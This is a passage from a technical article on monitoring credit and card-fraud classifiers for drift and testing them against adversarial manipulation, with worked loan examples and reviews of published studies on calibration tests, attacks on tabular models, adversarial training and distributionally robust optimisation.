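q = (flagged share − 19.2%) / (60% − 19.2%)

After the label shift, the flagged share is 20.4%, and the formula gives the correct default rate of 3%. The calculation needs two decimal places (19.18% and 20.41%). It works even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, because it uses only the flags.

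Lipton and colleagues state three conditions. The shift must be label shift, the old data must contain every outcome that occurs in the new data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. With two outcomes, the last condition means that the model must flag defaulters and other borrowers at different rates, because otherwise the formula would divide by zero.

A model that barely distinguishes the two groups gives very uncertain estimates. Here, dividing by 0.408 multiplies the sampling error in the flagged share by about 2.5. With 1,000 new loans, the 95% margin of error for the default rate is about 6 percentage points either way, which makes the estimate useless. With 100,000 loans, it is about 0.6 points, which is just enough to tell 3% from 2%. If the outcome is rare, chance can produce a negative estimate.

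The method fails under other types of shift. After the covariate shift, the flagged share is 40%, and the formula gives a default rate of 51%, although the true rate is 3%. After the concept drift, the flagged share is still 20%, so the estimate stays at 2%.

Lipton and colleagues suggest checking the label shift assumption by reweighting the old cases to match the estimated default rate, then comparing their inputs with those of the new cases. A large difference is evidence against label shift. The check doesn't help with only two groups, because some default rate will fit almost any flagged share, but it becomes useful when the bank has many inputs. A good match doesn't prove label shift, since covariate shift or a mixture of shifts could produce the same inputs.

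### Missed payments and other early outcomes

A missed payment is a partial outcome, so it can reveal concept drift before any loan defaults. Suppose that in past years 3% of group B borrowers missed a payment within the first three months and twice as many, 6%, eventually defaulted. If 5.5% of new group B borrowers miss an early payment, the bank can predict that 11% will default.

Even a small sample may be enough to detect the concept drift. Among 400 group B loans, the bank would normally expect 12 early missed payments, with a standard deviation of 3.4. After the drift it would expect 22, almost three standard deviations more. The bank could see this increase after three months instead of a year.

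Predicting defaults from early missed payments fails if the usual ratio between the two changes. A payment holiday reduces early missed payments, and a fault in the direct debit system increases them, without a matching change in borrowers' risk of default. Early missed payments may also be a poor guide to defaults caused by later job losses.

The following table compares the methods when the true default rate is 3%. For the last row, we assume that the ratio of 2 holds in both groups.

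| Estimated default rate | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the model's probabilities | 3% | 2% | 2.02% |
| Label shift formula | 51% | 2% | 3% |
| Twice the rate of early missed payments | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Card issuers and insurers can sometimes learn outcomes sooner by investigating a random sample of payments or claims. The sample has to be random because customers notice and report some kinds of fraud sooner than others. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) examines how to combine 20 to 100 checked cases with 1,000 unchecked ones to estimate accuracy, AUC and calibration error. Lenders can't do the same for new loans, because an investigation today can't establish whether a borrower will default next year.

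### An experiment with card payments

Solozobov tested several early indicators together on 590,540 online card payments from the public IEEE-CIS dataset, which covers 182 days. Solozobov trained a simple logistic regression on the first 30 days, then combined changes in its scores and inputs with its uncertainty for each of the next five 30-day periods. The paper also describes four other kinds of indicator, including early outcomes, but the experiment did not use them.

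| Injected change | Periods in which the indicators responded |
|---|---|
| Covariate shift | 5 of 5 |
| Covariate shift and concept drift together | 5 of 5 |
| Concept drift with unchanged inputs | 0 of 5 |

The two perfect results are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the input changes were very large, with a PSI of 12.9 to 15.1 against a usual upper limit of 0.25. The experiment also counted a change as detected when the combined score was at least 0.05 lower than for the same period without the injected change. A bank has no unchanged copy of its data to compare with, so the experiment does not show how often the system would detect real drift or raise false alarms.

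The zero follows from the design. To simulate concept drift, Solozobov relabelled more and more frauds as legitimate, which reduced the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% in the first period to 0.2% in the last. The inputs and the model stayed the same, so the indicators could not change, and the experiment illustrates the mathematical argument but does not test it.

The paper's main proposal is a sufficiency score. It measures how good the available evidence about a model is, rather than how good the model is:

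S = A × (0.2C + 0.3F + 0.3R + 0.2P)

Completeness, C, is the share of recent decisions with known outcomes. Freshness, F, falls as the latest outcomes get older. Reliability, R, is the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Representativeness, P, falls as new inputs become less similar to the old ones. The factor A reduces the whole score if completeness or reliability is below a minimum, so good values for the other components cannot hide a serious gap. When outcomes are unavailable, the early indicators provide estimates of R and P.

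In the last period of the concept drift test, the score based on these estimates was 0.294, the same as without drift, but the score based on the true outcomes was 0.008.

The blind periods of 30 to 180 days come from a separate simulation, in which the score declines according to formulas chosen in advance. After 60 days, the score was 0.418 without drift and 0.242 with concept drift. These figures follow from the formulas and do not measure how quickly evidence loses its value at a real card issuer. For example, freshness in the formulas halves every 35 days, so for a loan portfolio with a one-year blind period it would be practically zero even if nothing had changed.

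Solozobov treats a score of at least 0.8 as sufficient and one below 0.5 as insufficient, but has not calibrated the link between the score and any action. The weights are also a matter of judgement. In the simulation, the model's F1 was only 0.133, so the formula gives about 0.66 on the first day, when all the evidence is complete and fresh. The suggestion to verify outcomes at least every 30 days is therefore a hypothesis, as Solozobov acknowledges. A bank could still report the four components separately to show which kind of evidence is missing.

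### Testing the ranking once loans have matured

Once outcomes arrive, the bank can calculate the AUC, but it needs a confidence interval to tell a real decline from chance. *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) defines a 95% interval as one that would include the true performance at least 95% of the time if the analyst repeated the analysis on new datasets from the same distribution. An interval calculated from last year's loans therefore does not account for drift since then.

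With only two groups, the AUC has a simple formula. Write d for the share of defaulters in group B and r for the share of repaying borrowers in group B:

AUC = ½ + ½(d − r)

standard error = ½ × √[d(1 − d)/D + r(1 − r)/R]

Here D is the number of defaulters and R is the number of borrowers who repaid. In the example, d is 60% and r is 19.2%, which gives the same AUC as before, 0.704. With all 100,000 loans, the 95% interval is 0.693 to 0.715. With a random sample of 1,000 loans, it is about 0.60 to 0.81, and almost all of that uncertainty comes from having only 20 defaulters. In a sample that small, a rise to 0.775, as in the concept drift case, would be indistinguishable from chance.

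### Testing the probabilities

Backtesting compares predictions with the outcomes that followed. In market-risk rules, the word also refers to a test of trading losses whose result can increase a bank's capital requirement. For a single group with a single predicted default rate, the usual calibration test is the binomial test, which calculates how likely the observed number of defaults would be if the prediction were right.

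Suppose 400 group B loans have matured. At a default rate of 6%, the bank should expect 24 defaults, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.06 × 0.94) = 4.7. If defaults are independent, 33 or more defaults would occur about 4% of the time, so the bank could use 33 as the limit for a one-sided test at the 5% level.

At a default rate of 11%, the bank should expect 44 defaults, and it would reach the limit about 97% of the time. If the true rate were 6%, the chance of seeing 44 or more would be about 1 in 11,000.

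If the bank makes its 20,000 group B loans evenly over a year, it makes 400 in about a week, but it has to wait a year for their outcomes. If it makes another 20,000 loans to group B in the meantime, they will lose an average of 194 euros each instead of earning 76, under the earlier cost assumptions, a total difference of 5.4 million euros. For a change this large, the delay limits how soon the bank can detect it, and a bigger sample would not help. Smaller changes also require larger samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6% to 7%, the bank would need about 3,700 matured loans.

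The test's main weakness is that it assumes defaults are independent. Suppose group B's long-run default rate is 6%, but the rate in individual years varies around it with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. The number of defaults among 400 loans then has a standard deviation of about 7.6 instead of 4.7, and 33 defaults would be unremarkable. Testing more loans from the same year would not remove this variation between years. A failed binomial test is therefore evidence about that year's default rate, but not necessarily about the long-run PD.

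The bank should also test each group separately. In the earlier example where it misapplied the label shift formula to concept drift, a test of the whole portfolio would show nothing wrong, even though group B had about 430 more defaults than predicted, or about 11 standard deviations.

When a model produces many different scores, one way to summarize its calibration across all of them is to fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions. If the model is calibrated, the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0. Shoeibi and colleagues classed calibration as poor if the slope was outside 0.8 to 1.25, if the intercept was more than 0.5 from zero, or if predicted and observed rates differed by an average of more than 5 percentage points across ten bins. They set these limits before interpreting the results so that they could not choose them to suit a conclusion.

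They also describe the limits as rules of thumb that don't reflect a portfolio's costs. In the concept drift case, the average difference is only 1 percentage point, well within the limit of 5, because predictions are still right for the 80% of borrowers in group A. Yet the model understates expected loss by a third. The slope of 1.36 and the intercept of 1.65 would both reveal the problem.

### Tests that allow repeated looks

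Loans mature continuously, so a bank will want to test its model every month. But repeated tests of outcomes cause extra false alarms, just as repeated tests of inputs do. If the bank runs a two-sided 5% test on all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compares several remedies in simulations. Repeated t-tests without a correction far exceeded the intended 5% false alarm rate. Cumulative sum (CUSUM) methods, which add up deviations over time, came close to 5% and seemed the best choice for detecting changes of any size. Other methods were more reliable when the aim was to ignore changes smaller than a tolerated amount.

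Another kind of sequential test allows the bank to look as often as it likes. For group B, it could work like this:

1. Start with a value of 1.
2. For each matured loan that defaulted, multiply the value by 0.11/0.06 = 1.83. For each one that did not, multiply it by 0.89/0.94 = 0.947.
3. Raise an alarm if the value ever reaches 20.

Each factor is the probability of the outcome at a default rate of 11% divided by its probability at 6%. If the true rate is 6%, the average factor is 0.06 × 1.83 + 0.94 × 0.947 = 1, so the value does not grow on average. In that case, Ville's inequality, which Solozobov recommends as a basis for future monitoring, guarantees that the chance of the value ever reaching 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the bank checks it.

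If the true default rate is 11%, the value reaches 20, on average, after fewer than 200 matured loans. With 44 defaults among 400 loans, the value would be about 1,350.

The test works best if the bank guesses the size of the change correctly. With 33 defaults among 400 loans, enough to fail the binomial test, the value would be only 0.94, because an observed rate of 8.25% fits a true rate of 11% no better than one of 6%. If the true rate were 8%, the value would tend to shrink, and the bank might never get an alarm. To avoid this, the bank can calculate separate values for alternatives of, say, 7%, 8% and 11%, and raise an alarm when their average reaches 20, which preserves the 5% guarantee. As with the binomial test, a single bad year can trigger an alarm.

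The bank must add loans in the order in which they mature. If it added defaults immediately but waited a year to add the other loans, the value would rise even if the model were perfectly calibrated. The bank could instead treat each month of each loan as a separate outcome, using the normal default rate for a loan of that age. This would give an earlier warning, but a change in the timing of defaults could cause a false alarm.

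## Adversarial vulnerability

The tests described so far measure a classifier on the cases that happen to arrive. But a person who wants to get a loan or use a stolen card can choose what the classifier receives. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within stated limits, so that the model misclassifies it. A model can be accurate on ordinary cases and still fail on many altered ones.

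### Worst-case loss and robust accuracy

Write f for the model, x for the inputs of one case, y for its true outcome and ℓ for the loss, which is large when the prediction is bad. Ordinary testing averages ℓ(f(x), y) over many cases. Adversarial testing also needs Δ(x), the set of changes that an attacker could make to x:

worst-case loss at x = maximum of ℓ(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ in Δ(x)

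If the loss is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the model's accuracy is 1 minus its average ordinary loss, and its robust accuracy is 1 minus its average worst-case loss. Robust accuracy is therefore the share of cases the model gets right no matter which allowed change someone makes to the input. It can't exceed ordinary accuracy, because making no change is always allowed.

Suppose 100 applicants would default and the model declines 70 of them, so it catches 70% of defaulters in ordinary use. If 25 of those 70 could get approved by making an allowed change, it catches only 45% in the worst case.

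For a complex model, nobody can try every allowed change, so researchers run a search for harmful changes (an "attack") and measure accuracy on the altered cases it finds. The search may miss some harmful changes, so the measured accuracy is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

The definition also assumes that the change doesn't affect the true outcome. That assumption is safe for a photograph with a few altered pixels, but less safe for a loan. A borrower who pays off a credit card gets a better score and may also become less likely to default, so the new score could be right. A borrower who only reports a lower balance is as risky as before.

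### A linear score

Suppose the bank scores new applicants with a more detailed scorecard, which adds up points to get the log-odds of default. The earlier threshold of 7.4% corresponds to log-odds of −2.53. One applicant has a 10% chance of defaulting, or log-odds of −2.20. The bank would lose an average of 140 euros on this loan, so it is right to decline it. The applicant then misreports four inputs.

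| Input | True value | Reported value | Effect on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | 3,000 euros | 3,300 euros | −0.12 |
| Other debts | 8,000 euros | 7,000 euros | −0.15 |
| Share of card limit in use | 60% | 50% | −0.10 |
| Time at current address | 16 months | 24 months | −0.08 |
| Total | | | −0.45 |

The log-odds fall to −2.65, a predicted default probability of 6.6%, and the bank approves the loan. It would not have done so with only two of these changes.

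For any linear score with weights w and a largest allowed change ε for each input, the largest possible fall is

|w₁|ε₁ + |w₂|ε₂ + … + |wₖ|εₖ

The combined effect of an attacker's changes grows with the number of inputs the attacker can alter, so a model can be vulnerable even if no single input matters much.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 100-2, traces the history of attacks on classifiers. By 2004 researchers had shown how to fool linear spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues later found the same weakness in image-recognition networks and coined the term "adversarial examples". Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which changes the input in one step, in the direction that increases the model's loss. Madry and colleagues developed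 projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps and, after each one, brings the input back within the allowed limits if it has moved outside them. When the model's score is a linear function of the input, both methods find the same change, because the most harmful direction is the same at every point.

### Threat models and types of attack

A robustness figure applies only to a particular threat model, which is a set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most submit inputs and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between. White-box tests show how bad the worst case could be, so they are useful even though few loan applicants know a bank's model in full.

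| Attack | When it happens | What the attacker does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | In use | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it | An applicant understates existing debts |
| Poisoning | During training | Inserts or alters training data, or alters the model itself | A fraud ring gets its payments recorded as legitimate before the bank retrains |
| Model extraction | In use | Builds a copy of the model from its answers | A loan broker reconstructs the scorecard |
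| Data privacy attack | In use | Infers facts about the training data | An outsider learns that a particular person's record was in the data |

Vassilev and colleagues classify model extraction as a privacy attack, although it exposes the bank's model rather than its customers' data. It is often the first step in an evasion attack, because an attacker with a good copy of the model can prepare the attack on that copy without the bank noticing.

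Some poisoning attacks make a model worse on all cases, and ordinary performance measures usually reveal them. Others affect only a few chosen cases or inputs that contain a hidden trigger, so the AUC may look normal. Poisoning is harder to carry out in practice than evasion, but Vassilev and colleagues describe attempts to corrupt Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails. The attackers relied on the filter's continual updates.

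The documented evasion cases mostly involve simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, some with masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. Researchers also examined 4,600 webpages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The makers of these pages had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than calculated an optimal change. Vassilev and colleagues mention a successful universal attack on the security company Cylance's malware detection model, but this was a demonstration by researchers, and no criminal use followed.

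### Why image-style limits fit loan records badly

Image researchers often limit an attack by allowing each pixel to change by at most a small amount, ε. All pixels use the same scale, so the limit means roughly the same thing for every pixel. But the fields in a loan record have different units, so the meaning of ε depends on how the analyst rescales them.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, rescaled each continuous input in their LendingClub data to run from 0 to 1 and set the limit ε at 0.1. The median annual income in the data was 64,000 dollars and the highest was 8.7 million, so a tenth of the full range would be about 870,000 dollars. They removed implausible values before rescaling but do not give the new maximum, so the limit has no clear meaning in dollars. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, also set ε at 0.1,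 but measured it in standard deviations. A tenth of a standard deviation of income in the first study would be only about 6,000 dollars.

A single limit also does not account for who controls each field. An applicant can misstate an income but can't edit a credit bureau's records. Some changes are possible but take more effort, such as moving money between accounts for months to fake a salary. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit does not measure the effort or expense to an attacker.

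Fields must also be consistent with one another. A 10,000 euro loan over 36 months at 1% interest a month has a monthly instalment of 332 euros. An attack that lowers only the instalment to 300 euros creates an impossible record, because 300 euros a month at that rate and term would repay a loan of only about 9,030 euros. Attacks can also put invalid values in categorical fields. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* (2026), an unconstrained attack put values as high as 247,739 into a categorical field. A constrained version kept the records valid and took little extra time.

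Zeng and colleagues measured how much these rules matter by attacking the same neural networks in several ways. The figures below are average counts of changed predictions on valid records.

| Treatment of the rules | LendingClub loans | Online card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Attack first, then discard invalid records | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| Repair each record during the attack | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repair records and freeze fields outside the attacker's control | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

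A bank that used only the first method would wrongly conclude that its credit model was almost immune, because the attack had been searching impossible records.

The third row is surprising for the loans, because freezing fields can't help an attacker who searches perfectly. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the freeze. Without the freeze, the repair step enforced only the instalment formula, and about a quarter of the altered records broke some other rule. Freezing the fields probably prevented these violations. For the card payments, freezing removed nearly all the successful attacks because the model relied mainly on fields that the payer doesn't control.

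These counts include any changed prediction, so some may be cases where the attack made a good borrower look risky, which no applicant would want. The counts are better for comparing test methods than for estimating losses. They also suggest that listing the inputs an applicant controls and checking how much the model depends on them is a useful first step, and it needs no attack software.

### Results on credit and phishing data

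*TabularBench* (Simonetto, 2024) was the first comprehensive benchmark for tabular neural networks, covering more than 200 models, five applications and seven defences. Later work has added other types of model. Zeng and colleagues included tree-based models, which are common in fraud detection, and *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL.

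Djilani and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and required altered records to satisfy each dataset's rules. They used a gradient attack and a stronger attack that adds a slower search when the gradient method fails. The table gives the percentage of positive cases, such as bad loans or phishing addresses, that each model still caught.

| Model | Credit, unaltered | Credit, gradient attack | Credit, combined attack | Phishing, unaltered | Phishing, gradient attack | Phishing, combined attack |
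|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 | 56.1 | 52.6 | 93.3 | 71.5 | 56.9 |
| TabTransformer (neural network) | 70.2 | 36.9 | 5.6 | 93.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | – | 27.5 | 95.9 | – | 48.3 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9 | – | 10.3 | 97.4 | – | 16.3 |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 22.4 | 9.0 | 97.1 | 47.6 | 25.2 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 18.5 | 10.2 | 96.7 | 82.9 | 20.2 |

The models' performance without an attack was a poor predictor of their robustness. TabTransformer caught the most bad loans before the attack and the fewest after it. The foundation models were far less robust than STG but about as robust as XGBoost, so replacing XGBoost with one of them would not obviously make a bank's classifier easier to fool.

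Djilani and colleagues call these percentages "robust accuracy", but the percentages measure only recall, so a model that declined every applicant would score 100%. The attack limit was also high, although halving it made little difference on the credit data.

The comparison can have a different result for other manipulations. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under eight manipulations, several of which involve poisoning. TabPFN had the higher average score under all eight, although the difference for one of them could have been due to chance.

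Keeping a model secret is not enough to protect it, because an attacker may not need access to it. Djilani and colleagues crafted altered loans against one model and tested them on the others. Loans crafted against VIME, another neural network, cut XGBoost's recall to 10.2%, about the same as attacking XGBoost directly. Loans crafted against STG cut it only to 58.5%. These substitute models had learned from the same dataset as their targets, which would be harder for an outsider to arrange.

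Niewzwaag and colleagues tested a narrower threat on 396,030 LendingClub loans. Their gradient attacks could change only income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and the share of the credit limit in use, and they altered only the loans that defaulted. For the logistic regression, the results were:

| Test data | AUC | Defaulters caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.904 | 75.8% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 0.862 | 65.0% |
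| DeepFool | 0.870 | 56.2% |

The DeepFool attack looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the decision threshold. It lowered the AUC less than the gradient method did but got more defaulters approved. Moving a defaulter just past the threshold changes the decision but hardly alters the ranking that the AUC measures. A bank should therefore measure robustness at the threshold it uses.

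The AUC of 0.904 is suspiciously high, since the LendingClub models described earlier reached only about 0.61 to 0.66. An input in this version of the data may reveal the outcome. If the attacks did not change that input, the models would look more robust than they would be in practice.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds altered cases, with their correct outcomes, to the training data. In its full form, the developer chooses the model parameters θ that solve

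minimise over θ: average of [maximum over δ in Δ(x) of ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y)]

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because it has to repeat the attack as the model changes. Vassilev and colleagues consider it one of the most promising defences but warn that it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data.

In the study by Niewzwaag and colleagues, training on the fast gradient sign method slightly lowered AUC on unaltered loans, from 0.904 to 0.898 for the logistic regression and from 0.905 to 0.901 for the transformer, a type of neural network. The transformer's accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.6%, but the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 68.4%, which the accuracy figure hides. The bank could catch some of the missed defaulters by declining applicants at a lower predicted risk, but it would also decline more good borrowers.

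Zeng and colleagues also found that adversarial training was the best defence for neural networks on the three datasets with rules about valid records. On the LendingClub loans, it raised the area under the precision-recall curve during an attack from 0.105 to 0.316. They don't report how the retrained models performed on unaltered data, so any loss of performance there is unknown.

Foundation models allow another version of this defence. They base their predictions on a set of labelled examples, and a developer can replace some of these with altered cases instead of retraining the model. Djilani and colleagues report that this raised recall under attack on the credit data from 9.9% to 41.2%. An adversarially trained STG reached 81.5%, higher than the ordinary STG's recall with no attack. The retrained model probably flags many more borrowers, and recall doesn't measure how many of them would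 have repaid.

### Certified bounds

A certified bound is a proof that no allowed change can alter a decision. For the linear scorecard, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. Misreporting the four inputs can lower the log-odds by at most 0.45, so an applicant whose true inputs give a score above about 11.1% can't get below the 7.4% threshold by misreporting them.

The bank could protect itself completely against these changes by lowering its threshold to 4.9%, but it would decline honest applicants with a 6% chance of default, each of whom earns it an average of 76 euros. If it turned away 20,000 of them, as many as there are in group B, it would give up about 1.5 million euros. Robustness reduces ordinary accuracy here because the bank can't distinguish these applicants from those who have a 9% chance of default but have disguised it.

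Neural networks need more elaborate methods. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and uses the most common prediction. For some inputs, this guarantees that the prediction will stay the same if the input changes by less than a certain distance. Formal verification proves properties of the network directly, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it takes a lot of computation and is hard to apply to large networks. Either guarantee covers only a stated range of changes, so a proof that allows for incomes overstated by up to 10% doesn't cover a forged payslip that doubles the applicant's income.

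### Input verification and query limits

Verification limits the changes an attacker can make. If the bank confirms income and other debts from independent records, the applicant in the example can lower the log-odds by only 0.18. The predicted probability is then 8.5%, and the bank declines the loan. These checks take staff time and may put off some customers, but the bank doesn't have to change its model or threshold.

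Checking whether values look plausible is a much weaker defence, since none of the four false values in the example is unusual. Zeng and colleagues tested a filter that pulled extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average. It made no difference on the LendingClub loans and lowered performance on the other three datasets. Checks for consistency between fields force an attacker to produce valid records, but this may not be very difficult. *Constraint-Guided Prediction Refinement via Deterministic Diffusion Trajectories* (2025) reports altered credit records that broke the rules far less than those from earlier attacks and fooled the model equally well.

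A bank can also limit how many applications one person may submit, which hinders attackers who learn from the model's answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box attacks on machine learning models typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and some need only the final decision, not the score. A limit of a few applications per person would make such attacks much slower. But attackers can get around the limit, for instance by using several identities, and an attack prepared on a substitute model may need no queries. Strict limits would also inconvenience brokers, who have good reasons to submit many applications.

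### Why weak attacks prove little

A defence may appear to work because the attack used to test it was weak. In the phishing results above, the same TabICL model caught 82.9% of cases under the gradient attack but only 20.2% under the combined attack.

Many defences have failed in this way over the years. Vassilev and colleagues cite one study that bypassed 10 methods for detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences. They recommend testing with adaptive attacks, which testers design with knowledge of the defence. They also note that published results often cannot be compared because studies make different assumptions.

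The credit experiments by Niewzwaag and colleagues show how a test can mislead. After adversarial training, the logistic regression's AUC was 0.898 on unaltered loans but 0.947 on loans altered with the fast gradient sign method, so the attack seemed to improve the model's performance. The researchers explain that the model learned to recognise the attack's fixed pattern of changes. Only defaulters' records contained that pattern, so the model could use it to identify them.

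The altered loans must have been designed for a different model, most likely the original one, because an attack designed for the retrained model could not have produced this result. On a linear score, each change in such an attack makes a defaulter look safer or has no effect, and the other borrowers' scores stay the same, so the AUC can only fall or stay where it was. The experiment shows that the retrained model can recognise an old attack, but not how it would perform against an attacker who had studied it. When a vendor reports a robustness figure, a bank should ask whether the testers repeated the attack against the final, defended model, and which fields they allowed it to change.

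## How drift and adversarial vulnerability differ and where they overlap

A classifier can be vulnerable to adversarial attack from the day a bank deploys it and remain so for years, even if the bank's customers don't change. Model drift develops after deployment, usually because the cases the model classifies have changed. The two problems need different checks, but they become hard to tell apart once someone exploits the vulnerability.

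### Average loss and worst-case loss

Drift concerns the average loss:

loss from drift = average loss on new cases − average loss on old cases

Vulnerability concerns the worst-case loss, measured after the most harmful allowed change to each case:

loss exposed by vulnerability = average worst-case loss on old cases − average loss on old cases

If new cases come from the same distribution as old ones, the loss from drift is zero apart from chance, but the vulnerability can still be large. In the earlier illustration, allowed changes cut the share of defaulters caught from 70% to 45%.

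Drift can also improve a model's performance, because the model sometimes receives easier cases than before, but adversarial vulnerability can't.

| | Model drift | Adversarial vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The cases or their outcomes change | Someone can reach inputs on which the model errs |
| Onset | After deployment | Present from the first day, though losses start only when someone exploits it |
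| How a bank finds it | Monitoring inputs, scores and outcomes | Testing the model with deliberate attacks |
| Does retraining on recent data help? | Often, once outcomes are known | Rarely, because the new model usually has similar weaknesses |
| Does past frequency predict future loss? | Roughly, if the future resembles the past | Poorly, because attackers learn and share methods |

The last row matters most for anyone who estimates losses from historical data. Attacks become more likely when a bank's model handles them badly, which isn't true of recessions. If the bank checks 10,000 random applications and finds no false statements, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of applications in that period contained any. But that figure won't help it estimate later losses if a loan broker discovers next month which answers lower the score.

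Attackers who exploit a vulnerability change the distribution of inputs the model receives, so an attack in progress is a distribution shift. Monitoring can therefore sometimes detect an attack, but a bank may also mistake one for ordinary drift.

### Does one kind of robustness bring the other?

Both problems involve inputs that differ from the training data, so a defence against one might also help with the other. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this idea on 204 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Some of the 213 test conditions used images altered by computer, with added noise or adversarial changes. Others used unaltered photographs from a different source, such as ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of the ImageNet test set.

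Taori and colleagues measured "effective robustness", a model's accuracy on shifted images minus the accuracy expected of a standard model that does equally well on ordinary images. They made this adjustment because models that are better on ordinary images tend to be better on shifted ones too. Across models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to corrupted images and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks, so a model's resistance to attacks was practically no help in predicting how well it would cope with new photographs.

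There were exceptions. Adversarially trained models beat expectations by an average of 6.7 and 4.9 percentage points on two sets of video frames, which tested whether a model gave consistent answers for nearly identical images. But adversarial training had also lowered their ordinary accuracy, and on average they were still less accurate on these frames than similar models trained without it. Training on larger and more varied data helped with several shifts, though the best such model only reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

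These are image models from 2020, but later research found one reason the two kinds of robustness can conflict. A spurious feature is correlated with the outcome in the training data but may not be elsewhere. In a well-known set of bird photographs, for example, most waterbirds appear against water, so a model can score well by using the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can make a model rely more on such features, which makes it less accurate when the background no longer matches the bird. They also found that a spurious feature can make a model harder to attack while the correlation holds.

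In credit, applicants can easily falsify their income but may find it hard to disguise the sales channel they applied through. A model trained to resist false incomes would probably put more weight on the sales channel, whose link with default might disappear when the bank changes its marketing.

Adversarial training sometimes improves robustness to distribution shift instead of reducing it. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, analysed a simplified version in which they fitted a classifier, altered the training data to mislead it, and fitted a second classifier to the altered data. When the spurious correlation was moderate and each input could change by a small fixed amount, this often made the second classifier more robust to shift. When the correlation was very strong, the method helped only if the genuine feature was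 easy to learn. Their experiments used artificial data, but *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit on a real task.

The closest evidence from lending comes from Niewzwaag and colleagues, who also corrupted some loan records at random, for example by setting values to their minimum or maximum, which resembles a data fault more than fraud. Training their neural network on corrupted records raised its AUC on other corrupted records from 0.855 to 0.873, but lowered its AUC under a gradient attack from 0.873 to 0.863. Training on the gradient attack left the AUC on corrupted records almost unchanged, at 0.852. They didn't test models on later loans, so the study provides no direct evidence about drift. But resistance to the attack didn't carry over even to corrupted values in the same fields, so a bank has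 little reason to expect it to carry over to a recession.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) describes both problems in one formula. Instead of minimising the average loss on the training data, the developer chooses the model parameters θ that solve

minimise over θ: maximum over Q in U of [average of ℓ(f(x; θ), y) for cases drawn from Q]

Here U is the uncertainty set, the collection of distributions the developer wants to guard against. It usually contains every distribution within some distance, or radius, of the training data. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) surveys the many ways to define it. The worst-case figure is a guaranteed upper limit on the model's future average loss only if U contains the distribution that actually occurs (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, 2019).

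The choice of distance therefore decides what the guarantee covers. Suppose the bank wants a set just large enough to include the shift to a 60/40 mix after it opened the new sales channel. It could use any of these:

| What the set allows | Highest expected loss in the set |
|---|---|
| Up to a fifth of the portfolio moves between groups, and each group's default rate stays the same | 15 million euros |
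| Any change in mix or default rates with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of at most 0.105 | 56 million euros |
| Any change in mix or default rates with a total variation distance of at most 0.2 | 110 million euros |

All three sets contain the same 60/40 portfolio, but the Kullback-Leibler set also contains a portfolio in which 11% of borrowers default, and the total variation set contains one in which 22% do. A model built to handle such extremes may be needlessly conservative in normal years. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) also warns that sets containing implausible distributions can produce models with poor average performance.

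Narrowing the set risks leaving out harmful changes. The set in the first row doesn't include the concept drift case, in which more of group B had temporary contracts but the group's share stayed at 20%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) found the same weakness in image classifiers, where methods that protected against changes in the size of minority groups could fail badly after modest changes within those groups.

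Adversarial training is a special case of DRO. To see why, we need the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far cases have to move to turn one distribution into another. The version of order p pairs each old case with a new one, at distance d, and is

Wₚ = smallest possible value of (average of dᵖ)^(1/p)

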